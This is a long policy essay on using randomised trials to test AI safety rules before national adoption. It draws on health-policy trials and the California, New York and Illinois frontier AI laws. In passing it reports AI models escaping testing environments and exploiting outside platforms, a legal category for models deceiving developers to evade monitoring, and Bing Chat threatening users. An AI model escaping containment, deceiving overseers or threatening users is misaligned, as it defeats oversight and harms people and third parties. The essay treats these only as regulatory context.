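# Randomised trials as a way to test AI safety rules before national adoption: methods and lessons from health policy

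## Evidence-based policy in health and the AI rules that could be tested

Evidence-based policy means choosing public programmes and rules based more on measured evidence of their effects than on ideology, habit or intuition. It grew out of medicine, and its most trusted tool is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns people, organisations or places by chance to receive a measure or not and compares their outcomes. Health authorities have sometimes run such a trial on part of the population before extending a programme to everyone. The same method could in principle apply to AI safety rules. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and a national law could copy, change or drop any part of these laws. Whether a given part prevents harm is an empirical question,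 but counting incidents before and after a law takes effect will not settle it.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. About eleven months later, a press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), referred to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A before-and-after comparison would make the law look harmful, but few people would blame the law, because the models changed so much over the same year. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect such incidents to become more frequent as capabilities improve, whatever California does. Crediting a law just because incidents fell would be as mistaken as blaming it because they rose,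 but people are more likely to do it.

Regression to the mean is another source of error, alongside background trends. Legislatures usually act after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be more ordinary with or without a new rule. Almost any measure that a government adopts in response to a crisis therefore looks more effective than it is.

Rules can also change the share of incidents that are recorded. Suppose 100 incidents happen every year, and a new reporting duty raises the share recorded in the official register from a fifth to a half. Recorded incidents would rise from 20 a year to 50, even though the actual number of incidents had not changed.

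Comparing companies that follow a practice with companies that do not, over the same period, removes the effect of the trend but introduces selection bias. A company that invites outsiders to test its models may also be more careful in many other ways, so if it has fewer incidents, the outside testing may have contributed nothing.

### What random assignment does about it

If Y(1) is the number of incidents a hospital or company would have under a rule, and Y(0) is the number it would have without the rule, then the rule's effect on that organisation is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both numbers for the same organisation, but a trial can estimate the average difference across many organisations.

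It does so by lottery. Chance decides which units come under the rule and which form the control group, meaning those that go without the measure or keep the existing rule. Because the draw ignores everything about the units, the two groups are alike on average in every respect that existed beforehand, including the ones that nobody thought to measure. The control group's mean therefore stands in for the missing Y(0), and the estimate is a subtraction:

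average effect = mean outcome of the assigned group − mean outcome of the control group

Background trends and regression to the mean affect both groups, so they cancel out. The counting problem does not, because a rule that makes the group assigned to it record more incidents will make that group look worse. Researchers have to measure both groups in the same way, using a method that the rule does not affect.

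Random assignment makes the groups alike only on average. A single draw can put more of the badly run organisations in one group by luck, and such imbalances tend to be larger when the groups are small. For this reason, trials report a margin of error, and their designers calculate statistical power beforehand, which is the chance that the trial will detect an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. When a trial with low power finds no effect, the result is weak evidence that there is none.

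An invented example shows the arithmetic. A health ministry draws 100 of its 200 hospitals by lot and requires each of them to admit an outside safety inspector. In the year before, all 200 averaged 10 infections. Then a resistant strain spreads across the country, and 20 of the 100 hospitals refuse to let the inspector in. A year later the figures look like this:

| Group | Hospitals | Mean infections per hospital |
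|---|---|---|
| Assigned to inspection, all | 100 | 12 |
| Assigned, admitted the inspector | 80 | 10 |
| Assigned, refused the inspector | 20 | 20 |
| Control group | 100 | 14 |

Hospitals assigned to inspection had two fewer infections per hospital than the control group (12 − 14 = −2), a benefit of inspection. A before-and-after comparison suggests that inspection did harm, because infections in the assigned hospitals rose from 10 to 12.

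The analysis should include the 20 hospitals that refused, even though nobody inspected them. They were the worst-run hospitals in their group. The control group contains similar hospitals, but they cannot be identified and removed because no inspector tried to visit them. Leaving out only the refusers would give 10 − 14 = −4 and double the apparent benefit, but the two groups would no longer be comparable, which was the purpose of assigning hospitals by lottery.

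The accepted remedy is intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every unit in the group it was randomly assigned to, whatever it did afterwards. For a policymaker, −2 is usually the more useful number because some hospitals would refuse to comply with a national rule too. If the rule had no effect on the hospitals that refused, researchers can also divide by the share that complied. Here, −2 ÷ 0.8 gives −2.5 infections per inspected hospital.

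### From a tuberculosis drug to health insurance

Britain's Medical Research Council set the pattern for randomised trials with its test of streptomycin against tuberculosis of the lungs, published in 1948. Britain had far too little of the drug to treat every patient, which made it easier to defend choosing patients by lottery. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill drew up the allocation from random numbers and had it sealed in envelopes, so that no doctor could steer a promising patient towards the drug. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin and bed rest had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. Part of that advantage faded over the following years as the bacteria became resistant.

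In *Effectiveness and Efficiency* (1972), the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane complained that the National Health Service paid for many treatments that nobody had shown to work, and urged it to use randomised trials to find out which ones did. Besides trials of drugs, he wanted trials of how the service was run, including where patients received care and how long they stayed in hospital. The Cochrane Collaboration, founded in 1993 to collect and review medical trials, is named after him.

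By then American economists had already run a trial on a question of national policy, whether patients should pay part of their own medical bills. For the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran from 1974 to 1982, a team under Joseph Newhouse set up its own insurance company with federal money. It randomly assigned 5,809 people to plans that charged them nothing, 25%, 50% or 95% of the cost of care, up to a yearly ceiling of $1,000. People on the 95% plan spent about 30% less on care than people with free care, with little or no difference in health for the average participant. However, people who were both poor and sick fared worse when they had to pay.

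Critics later pointed out that many participants had quit the plans with charges, which could have upset the balance the lottery created between the groups. Newhouse and colleagues called this implausible. Nobody disputes that the experiment could not measure how having insurance, rather than none, affects health, because every participant was insured.

Oregon tested that question in 2008, more or less by accident. The state could afford to add only a limited number of adults to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and nearly 90,000 had joined the waiting list. Officials held a lottery and invited 29,835 people to apply. Only about 30% of those invited both applied and proved eligible, so the researchers, led by Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein, faced the refusal problem from the hospital example on a much larger scale. They compared everyone who won the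 lottery with those who lost, then divided the difference by the increase in the share of people covered that resulted from winning.

After about two years, Medicaid coverage had increased people's use of care and eased their financial strain, but had not produced a statistically significant change in any of four measures of physical health. All four measures moved in the favourable direction, and how much the trial could rule out varied between them. The researchers could reject an improvement in blood pressure as large as earlier studies had led them to expect, but they could not do the same for blood sugar, so a worthwhile benefit there remained possible. The results therefore do not prove that Medicaid does not work, as some commentators claimed. It is also not quite right to defend Medicaid by saying that the study was simply too small, because it was informative about blood pressure.

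### Treatments, programmes and rules

In the streptomycin trial, doctors gave patients a defined dose of a treatment and observed how they responded. Oregon tested a programme that the state offered to people, who then decided whether to take it up. Any effect on their health depended on appointments, prescriptions and their own habits. This makes a programme's results harder to interpret than a treatment's, but both are meant to benefit the people who receive them.

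A rule that binds organisations protects patients, customers or strangers only indirectly. The law applies to a hospital or a company, whose managers decide how to comply. They may change how the organisation works or merely produce the required document. If a trial of the rule gives a disappointing result, the rule may have been useless, or it may have been sound but not enforced, or followed only on paper. Measuring only the final harm cannot distinguish these explanations, so the trial also has to record what the organisations did.

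The unit of random assignment also changes, usually from the patient to the organisation or region, and there are far fewer of those than there are patients. Researchers often respond with a cluster trial, which assigns whole groups such as hospitals and measures many outcomes within each one. A trial in Kenya used this kind of design for inspections of health facilities, so a binding rule can be randomly assigned.

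Rules are also prone to spillover, meaning they affect units that the lottery did not assign to follow them. If one AI company has to publish how it tests for dangerous behaviour, its competitors can read the document and copy the tests. The control group then improves too, and the difference between the groups understates the rule's effect.

### The AI rules in place in December 2026

The three state laws share most of their definitions. SB 53, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The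 New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, use the same two thresholds.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 (final version) | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
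| Large developers publish a safety framework | from 1 January 2026 | from 1 January 2027 | from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | none | none | from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

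California acted first, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York then rewrote its own act to bring it closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. That office has opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team on 17 November. In Illinois, companies must file a disclosure statement with the state and protect whistleblowers from 2027, and the framework and audit duties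 begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The safety framework is a public document in which a company explains how it handles catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model from theft. All three laws also require a shorter transparency report with each new frontier model, in which large developers summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions.

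The incident reporting rules cover only four kinds of "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its own developer to get round monitoring, outside a test and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers and injured nobody would normally qualify only under the fourth, if at all. Judging the reporting rules by the number of critical safety incidents would therefore probably mean comparing one very small number with another.

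An evaluation requirement is a rule that an AI model be tested for dangerous abilities or behaviour, by its developer or by an outsider. The state laws require little evaluation by outsiders. California and New York make large developers describe their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but set no minimum amount of outside testing. Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) treats as the main difference from the other two states. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the company must hand over unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the company has met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework,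 but does not have to test the model. A company could therefore pass the audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

California may close that gap. On 18 November 2026, the Governor released recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations are not yet binding, but two related bills are already law. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

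Each of the three state laws applies from a fixed date to every company above its thresholds, rather than to companies chosen at random, so there is no control group inside the state. Companies elsewhere are a poor comparison group because the large developers release the same models across the country. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws together a de facto national standard.

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as an experiment that could supply real-world evidence for federal policy. They present it as a way out of a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed, though how much proof a government should demand before acting is disputed. The evidence they expect is mostly about the risks of AI: what the models can do, what goes wrong, and how companies respond. Official figures alone will not show what the law changes. California's first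 yearly summary of reported incidents is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by the start of 2029. Each will count incidents in a state where every covered company is under the rule, with no data on comparable companies that are not.

The parts most open to a trial are therefore those that lawmakers have not yet fixed nationwide. Nobody has established whether a 72-hour reporting deadline produces better information than a 15-day one, or only earlier and less detailed reports. The existing laws also leave open whether outside testing before a model's release finds dangers that the developer missed, and whether the developer then acts on them.

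## Three health rules tested by random assignment

Some health authorities have used lotteries to test rules. The Kenyan government inspected clinics in some places and not in others. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, changed how it paid hospitals in randomly chosen cities. The body that accredits training programmes for new doctors in the United States let some programmes drop part of a safety rule. All three rules applied to organisations, as AI safety rules do, rather than to patients.

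### Adding a rule: inspections of Kenyan clinics

Before 2016, Kenya inspected only private health facilities, and usually only after a complaint or an accident. About 4% received a visit in a given year. A national survey in 2012 found that 2% of facilities met minimum standards for patient safety. *Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2022) describes the new rule that the Ministry of Health then worked on with a World Bank team. The rule covered public and private facilities and gave inspectors a checklist of 471 items, including licences, water supply, sterile equipment and written procedures.

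Inspectors used the checklist to score each facility out of 100. They recommended immediate closure for any facility that scored under 10 or had no valid licence. Facilities scoring 11 to 40 had three months to improve before the next visit, and those scoring 41 to 60 had six. Either group risked closure if they had not moved up a category by the third inspection. There was no threat of closure above 60, but almost no facility scored that high. The average score at the start was 36.

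The researchers listed 1,348 facilities in three counties, including unlicensed ones, and grouped them into 273 local markets. Every facility was within four kilometres of the centre of its market, a limit they chose because 73% of patients lived within that distance of the clinic they used. They then randomly assigned the markets to three groups, separately for each county and size of market. Inspectors visited facilities in 90 markets. In another 96, they inspected facilities and posted a grade from A to D in the waiting area, and staff handed out 65,000 flyers explaining the results. The remaining 87 markets were a control group that kept the old system, and in practice nobody carried out the new inspections there.

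Randomly assigning individual clinics would have given the researchers many more units and, normally, more statistical power. But clinics in the same neighbourhood compete for patients. If an inspector closes one, its patients go to another, and if one buys better equipment, its rivals may feel they have to as well. If clinics had been assigned individually, many of those neighbours would have been in the control group, and the rule would have affected them too. Assigning whole markets kept most of this spillover inside the treated group. The researchers also checked whether control markets close to treated ones had changed, and found no sign that they had.

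Turnover among clinics was also unexpectedly high. About 19% of private facilities in the control group closed during the study, and new ones took their place. A trial that followed individual clinics would have had no final score for those that closed. The researchers compared whole markets, so they could measure the care available at the end, including at clinics that had opened since the study began.

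They did not rely on the inspectors' own scores, which existed only for the treated markets. Between March and August 2018, three to eight months after inspections ended, a separate survey team scored facilities in all three groups on the same checklist. The surveyors also interviewed 11,098 patients and watched 19,178 interactions between staff and patients. The main results combine the two treated groups:

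| Outcome | Control markets | Effect of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score, average facility | 35.5 | +5.2 points |
| Safety score, weighted by number of patients | 42.5 | +3.9 points |
| Daily outpatients per public facility | 41.1 | +7.8 |
| Daily outpatients per private facility | 11.2 | −1.5 (not significant) |
| Closure of private clinics that had no licence at the start | 23.8% | +8.9 percentage points |

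The rise of 5.2 points equals 0.49 standard deviations, or about half the typical spread between facilities, which is a large effect for a policy trial. The rise was more modest in absolute terms, since the average treated facility still scored only about 41, just inside the category that required another inspection within six months.

Weighting by patients reduces the effect to 0.33 standard deviations. Small private clinics improved the most, but public facilities handled 71% of outpatient visits, so the typical patient saw less improvement than the typical clinic. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. An AI rule that improved ten small developers and left the largest one unchanged would look good in an average across companies but do little for most users.

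An agency's own records can give a misleading picture of a rule's effect. In the treated markets, the government at some point shut 45% of the unlicensed private clinics, and an annual report could have presented that figure as the effect of the rule. The trial's estimate of the effect on closures was 8.9 percentage points, about a fifth as much. Nearly a quarter of unlicensed clinics in the control group had closed without an inspector's involvement, and many of the clinics that the government shut reopened, mostly without a licence. New unlicensed clinics also opened, so the number of patients using unlicensed clinics hardly changed. Public facilities in the treated markets saw 19% more patients than those in control markets. Overall use of health care did not fall, and prices did not rise for the average patient.

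The researchers detected no added benefit from posting the grades. Scores rose by 5.4 points with inspection alone and by 4.9 points with inspection and a posted grade, a difference well within chance. This is limited evidence against publishing safety results in general, because few patients noticed the cards. Despite the flyers, awareness of the cards among patients was only 8 percentage points higher than in the control group. Clinic managers did notice them, so the result is stronger evidence against the idea that a public grade shames managers into improving than against the idea that informed patients would choose different clinics.

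Few facilities responded to the checklist by box-ticking, although the scoring made it easy. Posting a page of instructions on the wall earned as much credit as installing a costly waste system, and a facility could have gained 34 points by completing all the cheapest items, enough to put the average facility beyond any risk of closure. Instead, clinics bought equipment and repaired buildings. Compliance rose by 3.4 percentage points on the cheapest items, 7.4 on those of medium cost and 6.3 on the most expensive.

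It is less clear that the clinics treated patients more safely. Before the trial, staff followed hand hygiene rules about 2% of the time. At the end, observers found no significant change in infection control during consultations, after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they were testing. Bedoya and colleagues take this as reassurance that clinics did not neglect unmeasured aspects of care to score well on the checklist. That seems right, but it also means the better-equipped clinics had not clearly changed what their staff did.

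The trial has no data on health because Kenya had no system for counting infections caught in clinics, and 45% of deaths went unregistered. Valuing a life at $50,000, the researchers calculated that the inspections would be worth their cost if they prevented nine deaths in eight million outpatient visits. Even with better records, a trial would need more than a billion patients in each group to detect an effect that small. The case for the rule therefore depends on other research linking the items on the checklist to fewer infections. Anyone testing a rule against AI catastrophes would also have to measure precautions and argue separately that they reduce the risk.

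Enforcement was also weaker than the rule prescribed. The team selected twelve inspectors after a demanding training course, but because of absences only about six worked at any one time. Strikes and vehicle breakdowns caused further delays. The cabinet had agreed to leave the control group alone for just one year, so only 6% of treated facilities went through the full cycle of three inspections. Closing a facility took 70 days on average, although the protocol allowed only one day. The results therefore describe the first year of an imperfectly enforced rule. Facilities that had been under the rule longer showed somewhat larger gains.

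The pilot cost $495 per facility, and the researchers thought this could fall to $285 in a national programme. The government decided to go ahead with one. The World Bank's *Driving Revolutionary Ideas into Practice* quotes a client of the evaluation as saying that Kenya would train inspectors in the remaining 44 counties and adopt almost everything from the trial. This was a statement of intent, made while the extension was still under way.

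### Changing a payment rule: Medicare and joint replacements

Medicare has traditionally paid for each service separately. For a hip replacement it might pay the hospital, the surgeon, a nursing facility and a company that rents out wheelchairs, and none of them gains by keeping the total down. In April 2016 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began testing an alternative called Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement.

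The agency gave each hospital a target price for the operation and the 90 days after the patient went home. Providers billed as before, and at the end of the year CMS compared the total with the target. With a target of $25,000, a hospital whose patients cost $24,000 each received a bonus of $1,000 per patient, and one whose patients cost $26,000 each owed $1,000 per patient. CMS capped both bonuses and repayments and required no repayments in the first year.

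CMS assigned metropolitan areas rather than hospitals, for a reason similar to Kenya's. Surgeons may work at more than one hospital in the same city. If those hospitals had different payment rules, surgeons could send the cheaper patients to the ones with a target price. The agency sorted 196 eligible areas into eight groups by population and past spending, then drew lots within each group, giving expensive areas a higher chance of selection. After exclusions, 67 areas came under the new rule and 104 kept the old one (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, *Voluntary Regulation*, 2021). About 800 hospitals had to take part, according to CMS's *Authority and Background*, whereas most of Medicare's earlier payment experiments were voluntary.

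Over about the first two years, the new rule reduced the bills for each operation by $790, or 3% of an average of about $25,300. Most of the saving came from sending fewer patients to nursing and rehabilitation facilities, with the share falling by 3.4 percentage points from 31.3%. Emergency visits and readmissions did not change measurably. Complications also did not change measurably in the main analysis, although one alternative analysis showed a small increase.

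Medicare did not detectably reduce its own spending in this period because it returned the savings to hospitals as bonuses. The trial therefore succeeded in making hospitals more economical, but not in saving taxpayers money.

#### What happened when hospitals could leave

In September 2016, 179 members of Congress signed a letter led by Representative Tom Price that called compulsory participation unethical and unauthorised. Price soon became health secretary, with authority over Medicare, and led an effort to undo compulsory models. At the end of 2017, CMS made participation voluntary in the 33 areas, out of 67, with the lowest past spending. Of the 279 hospitals that now had a choice, 73 stayed.

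This happened to help researchers, because every hospital had already spent two years under the rule, in randomly chosen areas. Einav and colleagues could estimate how much each hospital had changed its behaviour while participation was mandatory, and then see which ones left. A programme that is voluntary from the start normally yields data only on the organisations that join, so researchers can't tell how the others would have responded.

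A hospital might stay in a voluntary scheme for two reasons. It might be good at cutting costs once it has a reason to, and a scheme that attracts such hospitals works well. Or its costs might have been low from the start. If its patients already cost $23,000 each and the target is $25,000, the hospital gains $2,000 per patient without changing anything, and Medicare gets nothing in return for that money.

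Hospitals with low starting costs and hospitals that had cut costs under the compulsory rule both stayed, but low starting costs mattered more. Before the trial, patients at the hospitals that stayed had cost about $1,600 less than patients at those that left. The two groups differed much less in their savings under the compulsory rule. Hospitals that later stayed had cut their bills by $791 per patient and those that left by $665, a gap that could easily be chance. The difference was clearer for nursing and rehabilitation facilities alone, where spending fell by $518 per patient at the hospitals that stayed and $176 at those that left.

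The researchers estimate that the voluntary version was slightly better for society than the old payment system, but that it wasted public money on hospitals whose costs would have been low anyway. Anyone who simply compared hospitals that joined with those that did not would have mistaken an existing cost difference for an effect of the programme.

#### The legal test for national expansion

The trial was the work of CMS's Innovation Center, which Congress set up to test new ways of paying for and delivering care. Its founding law also lays down what has to be true before the government can extend a test to the whole country, as CMS's *CMMI Model Certifications* sets out. There are three conditions:

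1. The health secretary expects the expansion to reduce spending without reducing quality, or to improve quality without raising spending.
2. Medicare's Chief Actuary, the official responsible for its cost estimates, certifies that the expansion would not increase net spending.
3. The secretary determines that it would not deny or limit anyone's coverage or benefits.

Few public policy trials have a rule like this for how their results will be used. It requires an official other than the secretary to sign off on the costs, and it commits the government to criteria before anyone knows a particular test's results. However, it does not require random assignment, a minimum effect size or statistical significance.

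On 31 July 2026, CMS issued a rule that makes a revised version of the programme compulsory for most US hospitals from January 2028. In its fact sheet, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), CMS justified this by citing "strong evidence of cost savings while maintaining quality of care". Axios' *Hospitals on the hook for joint replacement costs* (2026) reports that the original programme saved more than $112 million in its sixth and seventh years and that the expansion should save $725 million over five years.

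*Certification of Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Expansion* (Spitalnic, 2026), the Chief Actuary's analysis, is more cautious. It starts with the latest evaluation of the hospitals that had to remain in the programme, which found that the rule reduced spending per operation by 3.4%, with a p-value of 0.12. If the rule had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 12% of the time. Those hospitals were not typical, because CMS had kept the rule compulsory only in the most expensive areas, where spending had been 16% higher than elsewhere. When the actuary's office reweighted the data to represent the whole country, the estimated saving fell to 1.6%, with a p-value of 0.47.

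That is weak evidence that the rule still changes how hospitals treat patients. Spitalnic still certified the expansion, which was reasonable because the law requires only that it not increase spending. CMS will set most target prices slightly below expected costs. After limits on bonuses and repayments, this discount would save Medicare 0.6% even if no hospital changed anything, and Spitalnic thought it unlikely that hospitals would become more expensive in response.

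Average spending on joint replacement fell in both groups over the life of the programme, by 10.8% in the hospitals under the rule and by 8.3% in the comparison group, partly because many more patients had the operation without staying overnight. A before-and-after comparison of the hospitals under the rule would have given a figure more than four times the rule's estimated effect.

Spitalnic attributes the uncertainty of the national estimate to the small number of participating hospitals with below-average spending. Eight years earlier, the government had made the programme voluntary in the cheaper areas and allowed hospitals there to leave, so it knew least about low-spending hospitals when it had to decide about the whole country.

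### Relaxing a safety rule: doctors' working hours

In 1984 eighteen-year-old Libby Zion died in a New York hospital, and the investigation that followed drew attention to the long hours worked by residents, who are doctors in training. New York limited residents to 80 hours a week in 1989. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), a private body whose approval American residency programmes need, applied the same limit nationally in 2003. In 2011 it also limited first-year residents to 16 hours per shift, according to *Impact of work hour restrictions on the operative experience of general surgical residents*.

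The shift limit's effect on patient safety was unclear. Tired doctors make mistakes, but shorter shifts mean doctors hand over their patients more often, and information gets lost each time. Surgeons also complained that residents had to leave in the middle of operations. The ACGME had imposed the limit everywhere at once, so there was no control group.

Two groups of researchers persuaded the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) to suspend part of its 2011 duty-hour rules for some residency programmes so that the rules could be tested. The FIRST trial covered general surgery and iCOMPARE covered internal medicine. Programmes chose whether to enter, and those that did were randomly assigned to one of two groups. Half kept the 2011 rules and served as the control group. The others were exempt from the limits on shift length and the minimum time off between shifts, but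 still had to observe the 80-hour week, averaged over four weeks, and give residents one day off in seven. Critics objected that the researchers had not asked patients or residents for consent.

| | FIRST | iCOMPARE |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 117 | 63 |
| Academic year | 2014–15 | 2015–16 |
| Main patient outcome | Death or serious complication within 30 days of surgery | Change in 30-day death rate from the previous year |
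| Result with flexible hours | 9.1% | from 12.6% to 12.5% |
| Result with standard hours | 9.0% | from 12.7% to 12.2% |
| Main patient results published | February 2016 | March 2019 |

The trials used a non-inferiority design, which tested whether longer shifts made outcomes worse by more than an amount the researchers fixed beforehand, not whether they were better. This design suits the relaxation of a safety rule, where the burden of proof is on those who want to relax it. A non-inferiority trial succeeds only if its margin of error excludes a harm that large, so a small or careless study will tend to fail.

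The value of such a result depends on how large an increase in harm the trial can rule out. In FIRST, a team led by the surgeon Karl Bilimoria analysed 138,691 operations and could rule out an increase of more than about 6% in the odds of death or a serious complication. From a starting rate of 9%, that is roughly half a percentage point.

iCOMPARE left more room for harm. According to its published protocol, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety and Resident Education (iCOMPARE) trial*, the researchers compared each programme's death rate among Medicare patients with its own rate the year before. This removes permanent differences between hospitals that treat sicker and healthier people. They had set the margin at one percentage point, and the upper limit of their estimate came to 0.93, so the flexible rules passed. But one percentage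 point is one extra death for every hundred patients, which few people would call negligible. The death rate had in fact fallen by about 0.4 points more under the standard rules, a difference that may well have been chance.

The results for residents were mixed. Surgical residents with flexible hours were about half as likely to report leaving during an operation (7.0% against 13.2%), and they handed over patients with unresolved problems less often. They did not report significantly more dissatisfaction with their education or well-being overall, though they complained more about lost time for family and rest. In iCOMPARE, first-year residents in the flexible programmes were considerably more likely to be dissatisfied with their well-being, while the directors of those programmes were more satisfied with the teaching. Average sleep differed by only about ten minutes a day between the two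 groups of residents.

Ten minutes is small enough to raise doubt about what the trial compared. The waiver permitted longer shifts but did not require them, and *Pediatric resident’s perception of night float system compared to 24 hours system* notes that iCOMPARE's study of education did not measure the hours that residents in the flexible programmes actually worked. If some programmes rarely used longer shifts, similar outcomes are less surprising and are weaker evidence about the effect of a 28-hour shift. They still show what happens when a regulator gives programmes the option, which is the decision the ACGME faced.

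The ACGME made that decision in March 2017. From July of that year, first-year residents could work up to 24 hours at a stretch, plus up to four more for handovers and teaching, as their seniors already could. The 80-hour week stayed. The council had the results of FIRST by then, but not those of iCOMPARE, whose findings on education came out a year later and those on deaths two years later. It therefore changed the rule for every specialty based on a trial in surgery. Neither group in that trial had worked under the new rule, since the flexible programmes had no limit on shift length. The later results were compatible with the change. If they had not been, the ACGME would have had to reverse a national rule that was already two years old.

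Without the trials, the council would have had only observational studies, which tend to link shorter shifts to fewer deaths. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients and physicians*, a systematic review, combined 25 studies of deaths within 30 days and found that the odds of death were 11% lower after hospitals shortened shifts. The two randomised trials among them showed no significant effect. When the reviewers excluded studies that covered more than five years, the apparent benefit outside surgery disappeared. One likely reason is that hospital care was improving throughout those years, so the longer a study ran, the more of that improvement was mistaken for an effect of shorter shifts. Some uncertainty remains, because limits of 16 hours or less were still associated with fewer deaths when the reviewers analysed them separately.

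### How rare such trials are

Bedoya and colleagues call their study the first randomisation of a regulatory reform in the health sector. FIRST began more than two years earlier, so the claim holds only if a private accreditor's rules don't count as regulation. There are few other candidates. Such a trial needs a regulator willing to hold similar organisations to different rules for a year or more, and to defend the difference to those under the stricter rules. Kenya's cabinet agreed to one year, and Medicare's compulsory trial lasted less than two years before politicians cut it back.

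Inspection is among the oldest tools of safety regulation, but the evidence on it is very thin. A 2011 Cochrane review looked for controlled studies of whether external inspection against standards improves health care. It found two, which Brubakk, Vist and colleagues describe in *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (2015). One was a randomised trial of accreditation in 20 South African hospitals, and the other tracked infection rates in British hospitals before and after inspections. The reviewers could draw no firm conclusion from them. Both studies combined inspection with extra support for the hospitals, so neither showed what inspection and penalties achieve by themselves. An updated review in 2016 still had only two eligible studies.

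## Deciding whether a rule should wait for a trial

Trials of rules are so rare that a government that waited for a successful one before regulating would hardly regulate at all. But if it never waited, it would repeatedly end up in the ACGME's position in 2011, with a rule in force everywhere and no way to tell what effect it had. People in AI policy have had a similar debate since 2024, but most of them have argued about whether AI is dangerous enough to regulate. Evidence that AI is dangerous does not show that a particular rule would reduce the danger.

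### The argument over evidence in AI policy

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, giving as one reason that AI rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had already written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. In an article the same year, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others asked that risks meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy.

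*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring too much evidence before regulating makes that evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to publish. In February 2023, for example, users of Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search assistant, found that it sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. There is also no data on an unprecedented harm before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986.

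Their other argument is historical. Tobacco and fossil fuel interests spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one is from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one is from the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047.

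The tobacco comparison is effective rhetoric, but it proves less than it seems to. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so people who asked for more proof in 1965 were disputing evidence that already existed. The case shows the harm of ignoring evidence, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to act before there is any. Secrecy is a better parallel, since tobacco and oil companies, like AI companies, knew things about their products that the public did not.

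After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) draw a similar lesson from the same two industries, that governments should require disclosure and have outsiders check companies' claims. They add that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. Because the science of testing AI is immature, they accept far more kinds of evidence than medicine usually does, including simulations and historical comparisons. They point out, for example, that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. They favour policies meant to produce evidence, namely published safety information, access for outside researchers, and reporting of harmful events.

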